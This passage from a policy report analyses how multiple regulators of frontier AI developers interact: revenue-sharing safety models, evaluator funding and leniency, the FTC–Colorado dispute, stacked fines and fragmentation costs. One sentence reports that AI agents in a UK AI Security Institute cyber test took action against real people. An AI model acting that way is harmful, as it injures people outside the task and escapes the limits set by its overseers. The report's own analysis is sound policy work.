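| Rule | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapting firm's profit |
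|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Adapting firm must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and adapting firm 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the two firms split revenue equally, any safety minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the adapting firm lowers safety. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing as before. At 0.5 or above, a product that complies is at least as safe as before. Laufer and colleagues proved that a harmful range exists however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. A rule for the developer alone never lowers safety. Suitable rules for both firms can raise safety and both firms' profits, because each can then rely on the other to do its share.

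The same effect appears when the firms invest in performance as well as safety, unless investing in one makes the other much more expensive. In Laufer and colleagues' simulations, it persists even when the firms can negotiate how to split the revenue.

The model has only one regulator, but several regulators could unintentionally create the same situation. Medical and financial regulators set requirements for a developer's customers, while the three state frontier laws set no minimum for the developer's own models. A developer could then leave more of the safety work to its customers.

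How much safety work a developer leaves to its customers depends on whether they can do it. A medical software company can check and improve an AI model's answers about drug doses. It cannot stop someone from asking the developer's own chatbot for help with a weapon, so the developer cannot leave that risk to anyone else. The theoretical model also assumes that safety is a single number, that the adapting firm can add safety but not remove it, and that neither firm has competitors. Adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards, so leaving safety to the adapting firm may be riskier than the theoretical model implies.

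### Who pays for testing frontier models?

Independent testing would give regulators the information that audits provide in Gailmard's model, but so far developers have largely controlled this testing. They decide who gets access to their models and in what form (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe a market in which outside evaluators mostly work when a developer invites or hires them.

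In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. According to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has begun receiving employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) welcomed the agreements but argued that they provide less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

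When the developer pays for the audit, regulators no longer need to decide which of them will buy it. But evaluators then have an incentive to compete by being lenient, because a developer can replace its evaluator more easily than its regulators. The evaluator gains from the contract, and most of the harm from a danger it misses falls on other people.

Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could go to another agency if one did not give a security the top rating. The ratings stopped reflecting the risk. The comparison supports concern about the incentive, but it is not evidence that any AI evaluator has softened its findings.

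Some rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for the same limit on fees as Illinois's audit rule, and for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. Under either rule, an evaluator can still hope to be hired again next year. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a fund whose administrator chooses the evaluator, so that developers cannot choose their own. Paying evaluators from other sources also raises questions about their independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum have overlapping staff and depend on money from the effective altruism movement, which has funded much work on AI risk.

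Publication can discourage leniency if outsiders can check the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that most evaluators could only send questions to a model and read its answers, and that developers' reports sometimes did not name the evaluators they used. Anthropic's safety policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed, promised the public and the government summaries of results but did not require any third party to replicate the results.

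Legal requirements for testing are still limited. The EU's code of practice calls for independent external assessors under specified conditions, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state approve evaluators but does not require developers to use them.

Governments also test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, uses public money to test leading developers' models before release. Other governments can benefit from what it learns, so Gailmard's model suggests they may spend too little on their own testing. Britain may pay anyway because it also gains expertise and influence that it does not have to share.

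Developers take part in the British tests voluntarily, so another government can interfere. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first. The United States wanted to do its own tests, so it was not free-riding, but its request left the British institute without early access. The White House reportedly reversed the request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

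Authorities do cooperate on testing. The British institute has worked with its American counterpart. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada will share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations. Exploring coordinated evaluations is a weaker commitment than accepting another institute's result in place of one's own test.

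Governments have good reason not to rely on a single tester. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one test took action against real people. It resumed most testing around the start of October. Any government that depended on those evaluations would have had to wait. A second tester would help in such cases, but a government that expects to read British findings for free has less reason to become one.

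## When do regulators pull a developer in opposite directions?

Two regulators can make different demands on a developer without conflicting. For example, a developer that reports a critical safety incident within Illinois's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. Whenever demands differ only in degree, such as how much testing or security they require, the developer can meet the strictest one everywhere and bear the extra cost.

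Two demands are incompatible when a developer cannot satisfy both. For example, one regulator might require a company to keep its chatbot's conversations for a year as evidence, while another requires it to delete them after 30 days. Neither rule is stricter, and a compromise of six months would break both. The company can sort the conversations by country if one rule covers only Americans and the other only Europeans, but if both rules cover the same people, it has to break one.

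Some demands lie between these extremes. A developer can meet both, but work on one makes work on the other more expensive.

### Tasks that compete for the same staff

In the simplest version of Dixit's model, effort on safety does not affect the cost of effort on privacy. His lecture notes, *Incentives for Effort*, also cover the case where it does. The company's total cost of effort x₁ on safety and x₂ on privacy is

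½kx₁² + θkx₁x₂ + ½kx₂²

The number θ lies between −1 and 1. If it is positive, each extra hour on one task makes an hour on the other more costly, perhaps because the same engineers do both. The company earns s₁ for each unit of safety and s₂ for each unit of privacy, and it works on each task until another unit costs as much as it brings in:

s₁ = kx₁ + θkx₂ and s₂ = kx₂ + θkx₁

Solving the two equations gives

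x₁ = (s₁ − θs₂) / (k(1 − θ²))

and the same expression with the subscripts swapped for x₂. A stronger incentive on privacy therefore reduces effort on safety. The table uses k = 1 and θ = 0.5.

| Incentive on safety | Incentive on privacy | Effort on safety | Effort on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

When the safety regulator raises its incentive from 1 to 1.4, effort on privacy falls by 40%, although the privacy regulator has changed nothing. If the safety incentive rises to 2, the company stops working on privacy. The privacy regulator can restore the effort lost at 1.4 by raising its own incentive to the same level, but the company's costs are then almost double what they were at the start.

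A single regulator in charge of both tasks would take this diversion into account and weaken both incentives. Dixit's formula for the strength of each incentive is p/(1 + (1 + θ)avk), which is 0.4 when p and avk are both 1. If two separate regulators each reward or punish only the result they care about, the same algebra gives p/(1 + (1 − θ²)avk), or 0.57, because neither counts the work its incentive takes away from the other. The joint gain is about 18% lower than under the single regulator. These stronger incentives are the opposite of the dilution that Dixit found when regulators can also act on each other's results, but they agree with Carrasco's finding that competing regulators push a company to cut costs further.

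If θ is negative, the tasks help each other, and stronger incentives on one increase effort on both. Better computer security, for example, protects both an AI model's weights and its users' personal data. The model does not determine how large θ is for an AI developer, and θ probably differs between pairs of tasks.

### Regulators who control different things

Regulators with opposing interests may each control a different part of a company's business. Baron (1985), in *Noncooperative Regulation of a Nonlocalized Externality*, modelled acid rain, where reducing pollution costs consumers in the American Midwest money and benefits people in the Northeast. The Environmental Protection Agency sets how much a monopoly utility may pollute, and a public utility commission then sets the price the utility may charge. Only the utility knows how well its options for reducing pollution would work. Baron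 compared what happens when the two regulators act separately with what happens when they cooperate.

A utility can meet a strict pollution limit or charge a low price, but doing both may leave it unable to cover its costs. It also has a reason to understate how well its options work, because one regulator might then loosen the limit or the other might allow a higher price. An AI developer would be in a similar position if one authority required it to test a model for racial bias while another restricted its use of the race data the test needs.

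*Incentives in Common Agency* proposes a way to align regulators who want different things. In AI, a safety regulator would monitor safety continuously and reward good results, while a privacy regulator would inspect the company's data handling only when its safety results passed a set threshold. The company would gain from a good inspection and lose from a bad one, but would gain on average. Working harder on safety would make an inspection more likely, and the company would benefit from it only if its privacy practices were also good. The two tasks would still compete for staff, but work on each would make work on the other more rewarding.

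The scheme has demanding conditions. The regulators must agree beforehand which task to inspect only sometimes, and the privacy regulator must be able to see the safety results. The company's aversion to risk must also fall quickly enough as its wealth grows. A company that values wealth z at z^0.6 meets this condition, but one that values it at z^0.4 does not, and neither does the company in Dixit's model, whose aversion to risk stays constant. Regulators that can only issue fines would struggle to make an inspection attractive.

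The paper reports promising early results from an experiment with similar industrial safety inspections in Delaware and Pennsylvania. Even if the scheme worked for AI, it could only ease competition between tasks, and it would not help a developer whose regulators issued contradictory rules about the same output.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The clearest recent dispute of this kind is between the US federal government and the states. In the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump objected that 50 different state regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also objected that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and gave Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example.

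The objection to 50 regimes is mainly about cost, because a developer can often follow the strictest one. The objection to Colorado's law is about incompatibility, because a developer cannot both give a truthful answer and alter it. The order gave federal agencies several tasks:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.
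- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws.
- The FTC was to explain when the federal ban on deception displaces state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.

The order repealed no state law. The Commerce Department also had to identify laws that unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and this requirement could be used against the safety frameworks that California's and New York's frontier laws require. But a developer can publish these frameworks without breaking any federal rule, whereas Colorado's law was allegedly incompatible with federal law.

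Many states kept legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, found that states had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. The sponsor of Illinois's frontier law dismissed the threat, saying her state was "pretty independent", and the bill passed almost unanimously. According to the report, the White House had given no sign of suing a state under the order or withholding money from one. By then, however, the Justice Department had joined a private company's lawsuit against Colorado.

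### The Colorado lawsuit

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers and users of AI systems in areas such as mortgage lending and hiring to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including that the law violates free speech and burdens trade between states.

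On 24 April, the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The law required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, which the department said would make them discriminate by race and sex. The law also exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

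If the Justice Department is right, the Constitution overrides the state's demand and a developer never had to obey it. But until a court rules, a developer can't be sure of this and risks a state penalty for following the federal view. Colorado paused enforcement against xAI to address this risk. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the pause lasts until the court rules on a request to block the law, which would come after the state's rulemaking.

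The legislature then changed the law before any court ruled on it. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law with one based mainly on notices to the people affected. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the attorney general had scheduled a 26 October hearing on the detailed rules and that enforcement was still suspended.

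The federal government and xAI therefore got much of what they wanted without winning in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that Colorado's new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit has not settled whether a state may require developers to prevent discriminatory outcomes, so a developer would face the same uncertainty if another state passed a law like the original.

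### Can obeying one government break another's law?

The FTC had already applied this argument to foreign laws. In August 2025, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to technology companies about the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws on online content and surveillance. The recipients included Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Ferguson warned that censoring Americans or weakening their security to satisfy a foreign government could be unfair or deceptive under section 5 of the FTC Act. His letter concerned online platforms, not AI models in particular, and did not find that any company had broken the law.

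The FTC extended the argument to state AI laws on 1 July 2026, nearly four months after the deadline in Trump's order. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that a company might be deceiving consumers if it steers its model away from what they reasonably expect, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that such a law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation, meaning that federal law displaces it even though Congress never expressly said so.

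Under the proposal, a company can avoid deceiving consumers by clearly telling them that its model puts other aims ahead of the ones they asked for. Unless state law forbids that disclosure, a developer could therefore comply with both governments by obeying Colorado and disclosing what it had done.

Even without disclosure, the two demands do not always conflict. Suppose an employer uses a model to choose 50 people from 100 male and 100 female applicants, and it picks 30 men and 20 women. If the model marks applicants down for career breaks that don't affect how well they would do the job, correcting this would make the model more accurate and reduce the gap between men and women, which would satisfy both Colorado and the FTC. But if the model's predictions are accurate and the gap remains, a developer that closed it would be giving the employer less accurate predictions. The FTC's objection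 is strongest in this case. The proposal named Colorado's revised law, but that law mostly requires notices, so it gives developers much less reason to change a model's predictions than the 2024 version did.

Privacy and civil liberties groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EPIC argued that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued in a joint comment with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future that the proposal would violate the First Amendment's protection of speech by making the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. The groups also warned that vague standards would let officials informally pressure developers. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also called for withdrawal.

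In a comment for the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) agreed with the FTC that AI companies have no exemption from section 5 and noted that the agency has already acted against companies for false claims about their AI products. The FTC's power to punish false claims about products is well established, but this does not show that it can displace a state law.

The statement was still a proposal in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If the FTC adopts it, the statement will explain how the agency intends to enforce section 5, but courts will still decide whether state laws are preempted. Congress could settle the question by statute, and members have introduced several bills to do so.

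### What a developer can do

A developer can offer separate versions of a model by changing its instructions or filters according to where the user is, without training a new model. This works when each regulator covers different users, as the EU and the United States mostly do. Ferguson's letter gives companies a reason to do this, since he suggested that applying foreign rules to Americans might itself be unfair. Separate versions do not resolve the dispute between Colorado and the FTC, because both protect the same people in Colorado. They also cannot resolve a conflict over how a company trains the single model behind every version.

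A developer facing conflicting rules can leave a market or stop offering one use of its model. If a state's rules cover only hiring and lending, for example, the developer could forbid customers to use the model for those purposes and keep its other business there. Withdrawal ends the conflict most reliably, but customers lose a product that may have been useful and the developer loses the revenue.

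A developer can sue to remove one of the conflicting demands, but it usually has to comply while it waits, unless a judge blocks the law or the state agrees to a pause. xAI sued early in Colorado and got a pause. It was less successful in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect and nearly three months after the governor had signed it. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department backed xAI in this case too. On 4 September, the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had delayed suing, and xAI appealed.

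The Minnesota case also shows that one government can oppose another's law without making incompatible demands. No federal rule requires a company to offer tools that create nude images, so xAI could obey Minnesota by switching the feature off.

A developer facing two conflicting rules can obey one and risk the penalty for breaking the other. Suppose that breaking rule A carries a 60% chance of a $10 million fine, and breaking rule B carries a 20% chance of a $20 million fine. The expected costs are $6 million and $4 million, so a developer that cares only about money breaks rule B, even though B's fine is twice as large. If B's regulator doubles its fine, the expected cost of breaking B rises to $8 million, and the developer breaks rule A instead. Each regulator can keep raising its penalty to win the developer over, but no penalty will make the developer obey both rules.

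When FTC and state requirements conflict, the FTC has less leverage until it has an order against the company, because it can rarely fine a first violation, while a state may be able to fine immediately. A developer would therefore choose which rule to follow based on how likely each regulator is to act and what penalties it can impose, even if the rule it broke did more to protect the public.

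## When do separate demands add up to too much?

Suppose a company's AI model causes harm worth 100, spread evenly across people in five states. If each state fines the company 20 for the harm to its own residents, the company pays 100, equal to the total harm. If each state instead fines it for the whole harm, the company pays 500. Those larger fines are stacked penalties, meaning that several authorities punish the same conduct without counting each other's sanctions. If only two states act and each fines the company for the harm to its own residents, the company pays 40, which is too little.

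| States that act | Total if each charges for its own residents | Total if each charges for the whole harm |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 100 | 500 |
| Two | 40 | 200 |
| One | 20 | 100 |

Expected fines that are higher or lower than the harm can lead the company to make the wrong decision. Suppose a service does harm of 100. If it earns 300, it is worth keeping, but a company that expects fines of 500 will withdraw it. If it earns 60, it is not worth keeping, but a company that expects fines of 40 will keep selling it.

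Charging for the whole harm makes more sense if each state is likely to miss the case. If each of five states has a one-in-five chance of imposing a fine of 100, the company pays 100 on average. If the states act independently, it pays nothing about a third of the time and 200 or more about a quarter of the time. But one state's case is likely to alert the others, so a publicised incident may draw all five fines and a concealed one none. That gives the company a reason to conceal incidents, contrary to the purpose of the reporting duties in the American frontier laws.

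The total also depends on how each law calculates its fine. The EU's AI Act bases its maximum fine of 3% on worldwide turnover, not just European turnover. If five jurisdictions that each accounted for a fifth of our San Francisco company's $20 billion revenue copied that formula and imposed the maximum for the same failure, the company would owe $3 billion. If each counted only its own share of the revenue, the total would be $600 million. Policies that credit one penalty against another can reduce the larger figure. Multiple fines matter less under the state frontier laws, which cap fines for a first violation at $1 million.

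### More inspection, easier targets

Demands can also pile up before anyone has broken a rule. Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, studied two regulators who share the cost of one firm's project. The firm's managers can work to lower the cost ("productive effort"). They can also divert money to themselves ("self-dealing"), for example by buying supplies at inflated prices from a company they own.

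The regulators have two tools. A cost target is an outcome-based incentive, because it rewards or penalises results. Monitoring is an input-based incentive, because the regulators inspect what the firm does and recover some of the diverted money. Only the firm knows how costly the project would be before any effort, which we can call its starting cost. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. If the regulators knew the starting cost, they could pay a fixed sum and let the firm keep every dollar it saved. Diverting money would gain the managers nothing, so nobody would need to inspect, whether there were one regulator or two.
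2. Because the regulators do not know it, an efficient firm can pretend to be an inefficient one and keep the difference. This profit is larger when the target demands more effort, so a regulator accepts an easier target to limit it.
3. Under an easier target, self-dealing pays, and inspection becomes worthwhile.
4. When two regulators pay the firm separately, the distortion that Martimort and colleagues found appears again. Together they act as if limiting the profit mattered twice as much, and the target gets easier still.
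5. Inspection limits the profit too. Managers who divert less money find it easier to do productive work, so the firm needs less reward for doing it. Each regulator gives this benefit extra weight and inspects more.
6. The easier target reduces productive effort, and the extra inspection does not restore it.

The table applies the formulas from the paper's example to a firm whose starting cost is 2, when the regulators know only that this cost is between 1.7 and 2.2.

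| Arrangement | Final cost | Diverted money recovered | Productive effort | Self-dealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cost known | 1.0 | None to recover | 1.00 | 0 |
| One regulator | 1.3 | 0% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Two, fully coordinated | 1.3 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Two that agree on inspection but pay separately | 1.6 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Two that coordinate on neither | 1.6 | 30% to 60% | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.15 |

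Two coordinated regulators do best overall. Two regulators that coordinate neither payments nor inspection get the least productive effort, but they inspect so much that self-dealing is lower than under one regulator. The lower self-dealing holds only for the example, in which inspection works only if both regulators take part. The example also has a second equilibrium in which neither inspects, because inspecting alone would be pointless. The finding that separate payments lead to more inspection, easier targets and less productive effort holds more generally, under some technical conditions.

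Gailmard's model of congressional committees gave nearly the opposite result, with committees leaving audits to each other. In that model, one committee's audit makes the other's less useful because both look for the same fact, whereas Caro Burnett and Carrasco assume that each regulator's inspection makes the other's more productive. Inspections of AI developers could reinforce each other in this way if, for instance, a privacy authority's records of who used a model helped a safety authority interpret an incident. Regulators who all ask for the same test results are closer to Gailmard's case, and are more likely to audit too little.

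Caro Burnett and Carrasco's result implies that uncoordinated regulators would subject AI developers to more audits but set looser standards for outcomes. If a standard capped how often a model gives dangerous help under testing, for example, they would set the cap too high. Current law fits this only partly. No American state sets a minimum level of safety, and Illinois will require yearly audits. But California's SB 53 left out the annual third-party audits in SB 1047, an earlier state bill, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

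Industry opposition and the difficulty of measuring catastrophic risk could be simpler explanations for the missing result standards. Regulators also don't pay developers, so easing a target saves them no money, and they have little reason to do it unless they want to limit the developer's profit for some other purpose.

### What divided oversight costs American companies

The most thorough evidence on the cost of overlapping regulators comes from *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025), published in the *Journal of Finance*. The paper defines fragmentation as several federal agencies overseeing a single issue. It uses text from 1994 to 2019 in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, where agencies must publish their rules, proposed rules and many other notices. The effect sizes below come from the 2022 working paper of the same title by Kalmenovitz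 and colleagues.

They gave each company a fragmentation score for each year, in three steps:

- A program sorted the Register's text into 100 topics, such as endangered species and health insurance, by finding words that tend to appear together.
- For each topic, they took each agency's share of the words, squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the total from 1. A topic that one agency handles alone scores 0, and a topic that two agencies split 75 to 25 scores 0.375. Nuclear materials scored about 0.39 and freedom of information 0.95.
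- They weighted the topics by how much of the company's annual report dealt with each. A company that devoted 60% of its report to a topic scoring 0.9 and 40% to one scoring 0.4 would score 0.70.

The sample covers 60,573 company-years of listed American companies. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared each company with itself over time and with others in its industry in the same year. They also controlled for company size, the range of topics each company dealt with and the number of words of regulation on those topics, so that the score would measure how many agencies were involved rather than how much regulation there was.

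The table shows what happened, usually a year later, after a company's score rose by one standard deviation, or about 0.027. For comparison, LeBow College of Business' *Regulators and Gatekeepers* (2023), a summary from Lowry's university, reports that the average score fell by about 0.10 over the whole period.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Sales, general and administrative costs | Up about 1 cent per dollar of assets, on an average of about 27 cents |
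| Productivity | Down about 1.5% |
| Return on assets | Down about 1 percentage point |
| Sales growth | Down about 4 percentage points, from an average of about 11% |
| Asset growth | Down between 5 and 6 percentage points |
| New stock market listings among close competitors | 0.67 fewer |
| Number of close competitors | 6.1 fewer, where the median company has 26 |

The effects on costs, productivity and profitability are modest, between 3% and 5% of a standard deviation of each. The effects on growth and entry look larger. Companies with higher scores also hired more people relative to their assets, which suggests they needed staff to deal with the agencies. They spent less on lobbying, perhaps because they did not know which agency to lobby. Small companies also became more likely to leave their industry, according to the published article.

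Agencies can burden a company by duplicating each other's demands or by making inconsistent ones. To separate the two effects, Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at Register documents that agencies wrote jointly, which they assumed were unlikely to contradict each other. For companies whose reports dealt mostly with topics that agencies wrote about jointly, the effect of fragmentation on overhead was about a fifth smaller, the effect on asset growth a third smaller, and the effect on return on assets nearly half as large. The difference was not statistically significant for productivity or sales growth. They concluded that duplication and inconsistency both cost companies something, but inconsistency costs more.

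This test is indirect because nobody checked whether the rules contradicted each other. Agencies may write joint rules mainly on subjects they already understand well, and rules on those subjects could be cheaper to comply with anyway.

The government also did not assign fragmentation at random, so companies whose scores rose could have changed in other ways. Kalmenovitz and colleagues repeated the analysis without companies that had changed industry, structure or size. The effects on overhead, productivity and sales growth remained, but some were smaller. Excluding companies whose assets had changed by more than 20% reduced the effect on sales growth by about 44% and the effect on overhead by about a fifth. The researchers also ran 1,000 placebo tests, matching companies to topics at random to check whether chance could explain the pattern. They could not find a shock to one topic's oversight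 that was large enough, and affected enough companies, to serve as a natural experiment.

Iftekhar Hasan and three co-authors report in *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that a one-standard-deviation increase in regulatory fragmentation made a company about 21.7% less likely to become a takeover target. After Donald Trump took office in 2017 and fragmentation fell sharply, the companies that had faced the most fragmentation became more attractive targets relative to others. However, the total volume of federal regulation also fell, so the change in takeovers may be partly due to lighter rules rather than less overlap between agencies.

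These figures don't measure the benefit of the regulation. If two agencies make a chemical company spend more on preventing leaks, its overhead rises and its profits fall, and the data would show a cost whether or not the leaks stopped. Kalmenovitz and colleagues caution that their findings are not conclusive about whether federal regulation works. A regulator could accept every number in the table and still reasonably prefer two agencies to one if the second prevented enough harm.

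The score also leaves out state and foreign regulators, which make most of the demands specific to frontier AI. If the same pattern holds for them, the type of overlap matters more than the number of authorities. CSIS finds that state bills and international approaches share core elements, mainly published safety frameworks. This overlap is closer to duplication than to inconsistency, so the cost of having California, New York and Illinois all regulate the same models should be at the lower end. The dispute between the FTC and Colorado over altered outputs is an inconsistency, so it probably costs developers more than its share of the paperwork would suggest.

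### Are the costs large for a frontier developer?

Many of the published estimates come from organisations with a position on regulation, and several come from asking language models. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, estimates the hours a frontier company would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act and criticises the law's advocates for playing down compliance costs. The Future Society wanted stricter EU rules and used the low figures in its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) to argue for them. That analysis covers the heaviest set of duties then under negotiation, not the final Act.

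Official estimates exist for narrower or different rules. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, also published by AEI, discusses an estimate by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for its proposed quarterly reports from companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites Germany's Federal Statistical Office on systems that the AI Act classes as "high-risk". *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025), another AEI piece, covers AB 1018, a broad California bill on automated decisions.

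| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AEI, using language models | New York's RAISE Act, first year | 1,070 to 2,810 hours per frontier company |
| BIS | Proposed federal reporting rule | 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or 333 each if there are 15 |
| The Future Society | Strictest draft EU duties for general-purpose models | 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model |
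| German Federal Statistical Office | One high-risk system under the EU AI Act | About $600,000 at first, then $100,000 a year |
| Rinehart, using language models | California's AB 1018 | $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years |

These figures are rough. Three trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told BIS that 5,000 hours was far too low. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates in 2018 and found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Language models' estimates are not clearly more accurate, since nobody has checked them against companies' actual spending. For California's privacy rules, some models' cost estimates were ten times the official figure.

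Even so, the costs of the frontier laws look small next to what frontier developers spend. Suppose our company needs AEI's upper figure of 2,810 hours for each of the three states and can reuse no work between them. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in California's official assessment of its privacy rules, the total is about $850,000, or the work of about four full-time employees. At $395 an hour, a market rate for hiring outside engineers, it is $3.3 million. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), training programmes for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and forecasts for late 2027 run from $1 billion to $3 billion per model. The two totals are 0.3% and 1.1% of a $300 million programme, and even the higher one is less than 0.02% of the company's $20 billion revenue.

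The Future Society's highest share, 1.34%, would come to about $4 million on the same programme. So a think tank that criticised New York's law and a group that wanted stricter European rules arrive at similar costs, and a frontier developer could pay them many times over with little effect on its finances. Mowshowitz similarly argued in *RTFB* that an earlier version of New York's bill would burden only a handful of large companies, and only slightly.

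Such estimates may miss the real difficulty. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that AI systems are becoming too large and change too fast for human experts to check by hand, whatever the budget, and that developers will have to automate the checking. This argument is most persuasive for rules that apply to every product built on a model. It is less persuasive for the state frontier laws, because they require a report when a developer releases a new or substantially changed model, which happens a few times a year.

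The paperwork estimates also leave out delay, which could cost far more. If a new model would raise our company's revenue by 5%, each month of delay would lose it about $83 million, around a hundred times the $850,000 above. The three state laws do not require official approval before a release, so by themselves they should cause little delay. A regulator that restricted a model during an investigation, as the EU's AI Office can, would cost the company much more than any reporting duty. Several regulators that reviewed a model one after another would cost more than several that reviewed it at the same time, even if they asked for the same documents.

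The cost of staff time is harder to estimate because it depends on who does the work. A company can easily hire four lawyers. But if the four employees are among the few people who can test a model for dangerous capabilities, each report takes time from the testing it describes, and the company cannot quickly replace them at any salary.

Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size, so it takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. The $500 million revenue threshold in the state frontier laws exempts smaller companies from the heavier duties, and for a company at that threshold, $850,000 is only 0.17% of revenue. Broad laws on automated decisions often have no such protection. Rinehart's upper estimate for AB 1018 works out to $600,000 a year, which is 0.003% of our company's revenue but 12% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million. If many states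 passed such laws with different requirements, they could push out the small firms that build products on frontier models, leaving the frontier developers with fewer competitors for those products.

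## When are several regulators better than one?

Overlapping regulators cost developers money, but the overlap may also provide protection, because a second regulator can act when the first one fails. Landau argued for such duplication in a 1969 article in *Public Administration Review*, which begins with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. He thought public organisations needed similar spare capacity, and warned that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

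### Catching what another regulator missed

Suppose a regulator examining a developer's safety tests has a 50% chance of catching a serious fault, and a second regulator, working separately, has the same chance. Both miss the fault 25% of the time, so at least one catches it 75% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the two regulators gather their own evidence. Suppose instead that both read the same outside evaluator's report, which contains evidence of the fault 60% of the time. When the evidence is there, each regulator notices the fault five times in six. Each regulator still catches 50% of faults, but no number of regulators relying on that report can catch a fault it leaves out.

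| Regulators | Chance of catching the fault, each with its own evidence | Chance if all read the same report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 60% |
| 5 | 97% | 60% |

Regulators of frontier AI could easily end up relying on the same evidence, because few organisations can test these models and one published framework can serve three states. A second regulator adds more if it hires a different evaluator or uses other sources, such as whistleblowers and users' complaints.

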